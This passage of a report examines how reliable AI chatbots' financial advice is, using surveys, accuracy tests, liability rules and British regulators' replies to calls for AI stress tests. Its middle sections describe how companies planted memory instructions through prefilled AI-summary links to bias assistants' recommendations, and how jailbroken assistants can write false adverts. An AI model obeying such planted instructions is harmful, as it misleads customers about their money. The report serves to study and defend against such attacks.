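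Saturn has a commercial interest in these results. It serves more than 750 advice firms, and free chatbots compete with those firms for clients. Baxter reported in *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* that Saturn planned to launch a new product for these firms in September, the month it published the study. Saturn also asks in the study's summary whether moving from "excessive regulation" to safeguards on language models would get advice to more people. A strict marking rule suits a firm in this position, but that doesn't make the counts wrong. An outside marker could check a sample of the answers, and marking human advisers by the same rule would show how strict it is.

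The 43% also looks more precise than it is because it is based on more than 10,000 answers. Testers learn little about other questions from one model's five answers to the same question. If the 121 questions are a random sample of what people ask, the true average could be up to about nine percentage points higher or lower.

### Other tests of ordinary advice

Customers rarely phrase questions as a professional would. MIT Sloan describes research in which 1,000 adults wrote their own requests for advice on spending and investing, and sent them to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini. The researchers compared the replies with a model of how incomes, jobs, investments and taxes usually change over a lifetime. The chatbots gave sensible broad advice, which was to save while working, hold diversified stock funds, and reduce those holdings after age 45. They did less well at adjusting to shocks such as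 unemployment, and they let portfolios drift when they should have rebalanced them. More structured prompts improved the advice, so tests with carefully written questions may understate the errors customers get.

Advice can also be poor without containing anything false. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* reports a comparison of nine models with 190 professional advisers, all assessing the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers. Over 20 years, this could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested, with little reduction in long-term volatility. But the advisers' fees would have cancelled out much of their advantage, so a client who switched from an adviser to a chatbot might not lose much.

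University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* reports that recommendations differed between chatbots and also with the gender and race of the person in the scenario. The researchers didn't consider the advice necessarily incorrect, so a count of wrong answers would miss these differences. A tester who asks every question on behalf of the same imaginary customer would also miss the variation by gender and race.

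Several smaller tests come from firms with something to sell. Raconteur reports one by PsyFi Money, a financial comparison site, which asked five chatbots about the safest way for a beginner to invest in cryptocurrency. Claude wrongly said that the exchange Binance was registered with the FCA, although Binance had been under an order since 2021 to stop regulated activities in the UK. PLANADVISER's *Popular AI Chatbots Struggle With Estate Planning, but Pass CFA Exams* describes a test by a vendor of estate-planning software, in which free chatbots gave misleading answers to customers' usual questions. It also describes a separate study in which chatbots did very well on professional exams. A high exam score is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot gives good advice, because customers may leave out the kind of facts that an exam question would include, such as having to sell next year.

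All of these tests used general chatbots. Tarnbay's assistant has the factsheet, which should help, as better retrieval and claim checks did in Guo and colleagues' trials. Tarnbay can measure its baseline only by marking a sample of its own assistant's answers, and it should count false statements and omissions separately.

### How many people rely on the answers

Surveys show that a large share of people now ask chatbots about money, but they cover different groups and questions. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Is Now Giving Out Personal Finance Advice* reports a survey by J.D. Power, a consumer research firm. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* reports one by Intuit Credit Karma, which offers consumers credit scores. Randall reports one by the consultancy EY, and Raconteur gives an estimate by Lloyds Bank.

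| Survey | People | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| J.D. Power | 4,000 people | 40% had used AI to manage their money in the past three months |
| Intuit Credit Karma | Americans who had used generative AI | 66% had used it to seek financial advice |
| EY, April 2026 | Its respondents | 49% had used AI to help with saving or investing in the past six months |
| Lloyds Bank | UK adults | More than 28 million had used chatbots for financial guidance in the past year |

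The 66% figure covers only people who already used generative AI, so the share of all Americans must be lower. The Lloyds figure is roughly half of all UK adults, but Raconteur doesn't give the sample or the question asked. "Managing money" might mean asking what an index fund is or deciding where to put a pension. EY found that narrower uses were less common, with 21% having used AI for product recommendations.

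Most people who ask AI for financial advice may also act on it. InvestmentNews' *AI platforms are giving ultra-wealthy families flawed financial answers, study finds* cites a report by the public relations firm 5W and Haute Wealth, which says that 85% of people acted on the recommendations they received. The report also says that 66% of generative AI users have sought financial advice this way. Credit Karma gives the same 66% figure, so the two may share a survey, and the 85% probably applies only to those who asked. In that case, about 56% of generative AI users have acted on a chatbot's financial recommendation. That figure would count someone who opened a savings account the same as someone who moved their whole pension.

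More than a third of J.D. Power's respondents said that AI guidance had helped them make better financial decisions, about the same share as found their bank's advice useful. This measures how people felt about the guidance, and some may be satisfied only because they haven't yet discovered an exit charge.

### Whether users notice bad advice

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader spots it. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, asked a model how she and her husband should structure their business. The model firmly recommended one legal form, then recommended another after she added details. She told NPR that she would have accepted the first answer without her background knowledge. A customer without that knowledge might have had no reason to continue the conversation.

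An answer's wording is little help in spotting errors. In Saturn's test, wrong answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as correct ones, and the models rarely signalled uncertainty. The randomised experiment in *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that people correct errors less often when checking takes effort. However, its participants were reviewing labelled suggestions, not deciding what to do with their own savings.

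The British regulator, the FCA, has run experiments closer to the customer's position. Its *Money talks* describes two pilots. One used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rewrite definitions of financial terms for people with a lower reading age. The other compared how effective model-written responses were as consumer guidance, which doesn't by itself establish whether people notice a wrong answer.

To measure that, an experimenter could give customers an answer with a known error, such as a charge of 0.58% instead of 0.85%, and ask what they would do with their money. Half of them could also get a link to the factsheet. If few people opened it, Tarnbay should not count the link as a safeguard. The experiment would also need to include correct answers, because customers who distrusted everything would catch every error and still make poor decisions.

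### The added harm of an attack

An attack matters to the extent that it makes things worse than they would have been anyway. A simple estimate of the added loss is

$$N \times r \times (e_1 - e_0) \times L$$

where *N* is the number of people the attack reaches, *r* is the share who act on the answer without checking it, *e*<sub>0</sub> and *e*<sub>1</sub> are the error rates without and with the attack, and *L* is the average loss for each person who acts on the error.

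Suppose a forged notice about Quillmere's exit charge stays among Tarnbay's documents for a week, and 400 customers ask the assistant about the charge. The notice raises the assistant's error rate on this question from 5% to 65%. If half of the customers act without checking the answer, the attack misleads 120 more of them (400 × 0.5 × 0.6). At $300 each, they lose $36,000. If the assistant makes errors in 5% of all its 100,000 conversations, and half of those customers act without checking, ordinary mistakes mislead 2,500 customers.

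In this invented case, ordinary mistakes do more harm in total than the attack, although a customer who asks about the exit charge is 13 times more likely to get a wrong answer during the attack. The balance would be different if the forged document stayed for a year or was about a popular fund. Attackers can also choose an error that costs customers a lot and sends them all in the same direction, while ordinary mistakes are more scattered and some cost nothing.

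The baseline must be measured on the same claim as the attack. Saturn's 57% would be the wrong value for *e*<sub>0</sub> because most of those failures were omissions on unrelated questions. A baseline that high would limit any increase in the error rate to 43 points and understate the danger from forged documents.

Jailbreaks need a different baseline. If a salesman gets an assistant to write an advertisement that promises guaranteed returns, *N* is the number of people who read it, and the baseline is the advertisement he would have written himself. He could write one false sentence without a language model, but the assistant may save him time or help him write fifty versions for different readers. The attack success rates above 90% in the refusal benchmarks don't measure this advantage, so they can't be converted into an estimate of harm.

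### Instructions planted in assistants' memory

Companies have already tried to manipulate people's AI assistants. Many assistants now have a memory that carries facts and preferences from one conversation into later ones. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with buttons for summarising a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled message, which contained both the request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

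Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance. One financial blog wanted assistants to favour it on cryptocurrency and finance topics in all future conversations. Every company was a real business, and the researchers traced the practice to free tools that marketers use to promote websites.

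Microsoft documents attempts and says that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Microsoft does not say how many assistants stored the instruction or how many answers changed as a result. In a hypothetical example, a business owner puts the firm's reserves into cryptocurrency on a manipulated assistant's advice and loses the business. The report therefore establishes that companies tried to bias financial recommendations, but not that anybody lost money. Microsoft sells security software, including a product that can search for such links.

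OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, misstates the number of companies as over 50. This seems to be the number of messages. The entry is labelled as AI-generated.

This kind of prompt injection is harder to separate from legitimate instructions than one in a retrieved document. Because the user clicks the link, the instruction arrives as part of the user's own message, and markers around retrieved text can't expose it. The effect can also outlast the conversation. If a customer clicks in March and asks about investments in June, a filter checking the June conversation would find nothing suspicious in her question. Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust comments strangers have posted there.

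Tarnbay could prevent most of this by stopping links from filling in messages and stored customer preferences from affecting the choice of sources. Users of general chatbots can review their assistant's stored memories and delete any they don't recognise, if they know the feature exists.

The cause of a biased recommendation is not always clear. MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity offered links to tax refund companies that charge for their services, alongside the free government service. Users who followed the companies' links could pay for something they could have got free. But the companies may have ranked well in an ordinary web search, so the links aren't evidence that anyone manipulated the assistants.

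### Why cases may go unreported

None of these sources describes a case in which someone jailbroke a bank's assistant and it then misled customers. The sources are surveys, accuracy tests and a study of links in email, which were unlikely to find such a case, so the absence of a reported case is very weak evidence that none has happened.

The victims of a jailbreak normally never see the conversation. The user copies the text into a post or leaflet, and readers can't tell whether an assistant wrote it, or which one. A user committing fraud has good reason to keep the jailbreak secret. Someone who jailbreaks an assistant for amusement may publish a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to fake, and only the bank has the log that could confirm one.

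A bank that finds such a conversation may fix the weakness and close the account without telling the public, particularly if no customer has complained. Customers won't complain if they never connect a loss with the assistant's answer.

Ordinary errors may reach clients more often than public reports suggest. Randall mentions a warning from the software company Macabacus that most finance firms have sent a client an error generated by AI. Macabacus sells to finance teams, so it may benefit from the warning, and a wrong date in a presentation might count as such an error. But if even a fraction of the errors concerned money, public incident lists would be a poor guide to how often assistants mislead people.

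To confirm that a jailbreak harmed customers, an investigator would need the log, the model version and the published text, and would have to find people who acted on that text. Regulators can demand records from the firms they supervise, so they are better placed than researchers to do this.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

American rules on what financial firms tell their customers generally apply whether a person or a program writes the message. Gehrmann and colleagues explain that the duty depends on the kind of firm. An investment adviser may owe its clients a fiduciary duty, meaning it must always put their interests before its own. A broker must act in the best interest of an ordinary customer but isn't a full fiduciary. When it deals with institutions, it has to meet a looser standard called suitability. An adviser's marketing must not contain untrue or unsubstantiated statements,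 or leave out facts in a way that changes the meaning. If Tarnbay's assistant tells a customer that Quillmere has no exit charge, Tarnbay can't defend itself by saying that a model wrote the sentence.

The company that supplies the model is a technology vendor, and financial regulators haven't traditionally supervised such vendors directly, although Gehrmann and colleagues expect this to change. A vendor may also come under the rules for advisers or brokers if its product behaves like one. Tarnbay might recover some of its losses from the vendor under their contract, but it would still have a duty to the customer.

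Chen writes that FINRA's oversight report of December 2025 requires formal governance programmes for generative AI and human review of what customers see. However, FINRA's own guidance for 2026 in places only suggests measures for firms to "consider". The binding requirements are in older rules, including Rule 2210 on communications. Chen adds that SEC examiners check whether firms' claims about their AI are accurate.

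Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* notes that Britain has no AI-specific rules for financial firms. The FCA relies mainly on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore said in an answer to Parliament in February 2026 that the duty also obliges firms to act in good faith and prevent foreseeable harm (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Services*, 2026). After so many published tests, a firm would struggle to argue that a wrong answer from a language model was unforeseeable. Fidelity's guide for advisers, *Adopting AI in financial advice?*, states that the firm and the adviser remain liable for advice, whichever tools they use.

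A British firm's duties to a customer also depend on whether its assistant gives general guidance or personal advice. *Multimodal AI for Scaling Targeted Support* (Zhang, Bowden and Cummins, 2026) describes the FCA's plan for a category between the two, in which support is relevant to a decision but stops short of personalised advice. An assistant can cross such a boundary in one sentence, for example by following "Quillmere charges 3% if you sell within two years", which is information, with "you should choose something else", which looks like advice.

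In the European Union, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires investment firms to ensure that all information they address to clients is fair, clear and not misleading. This wording covers an assistant's answers as well as printed brochures. Other rules apply to loans and ordinary bank deposits.

These duties fall on financial firms, but the surveys mostly count people who ask general chatbots. A broker whose assistant misstates an exit charge could therefore be in breach of its duties, while someone who gets the same wrong statement from a general chatbot might have no regulated firm to complain to. MoneyWeek reports that the companies behind several of these chatbots said users should report inaccuracies and must always verify the answers. The British government has announced it will bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Regulation Tomorrow's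 *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA welcomes this and will work with the government and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to make it effective.

### The call for AI stress tests

Some British lawmakers think existing rules aren't enough. On 20 January 2026, the House of Commons published the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the result of an inquiry begun almost a year earlier. The committee received 84 written submissions, as well as letters from six major AI and cloud companies. By then, about three quarters of British financial firms were using AI, according to Mitton and Smith's *AI in financial services* (2026).

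The committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to harm. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) summarises two of its demands. The first is that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. The second is that the FCA explain, by the end of 2026, what its consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand these systems. The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of that year, which would bring them under direct oversight. Committee reports put pressure on regulators, who are not bound to follow them.

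Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejects the criticism in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agrees that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable, but doesn't promise a separate AI stress test. Instead, the Bank is analysing scenarios for the economic effects of AI, which it will use in its broader stress tests, and is working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests. It is also developing simulations with foreign authorities to learn when AI trading agents might all trade in the same direction and worsen a crisis.

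Wang and Saxena's experiment couldn't show whether one forged report would set off a crash, because their agents' orders couldn't move prices. These simulations address that danger, and one in which orders affect prices could test it. Breeden says firms haven't yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatens the whole financial system, but she expects the risk to grow, possibly quickly.

The Treasury replied that it was still gathering evidence on critical third parties and expected to make its first designations in 2026. Parliament published this reply on 16 April, with those of the Bank and the FCA, in the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). The critical third parties regime covers supplier failures and disruptions that could threaten financial stability. An outage at a company whose model many banks use would be an obvious example. A model that keeps running but gets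 exit charges wrong might not qualify, no matter how many customers it misled.

According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, the FCA replied by pointing to its existing rules, including the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. It also mentioned a scheme that lets firms experiment with AI on real-world data, and the Mills Review, which is studying how AI will affect retail financial services into the 2030s. A firm could use the scheme to measure misinformation by putting a false charge among its assistant's documents, asking the assistant ordinary customers' questions, and counting how often the false figure appeared in the answers.
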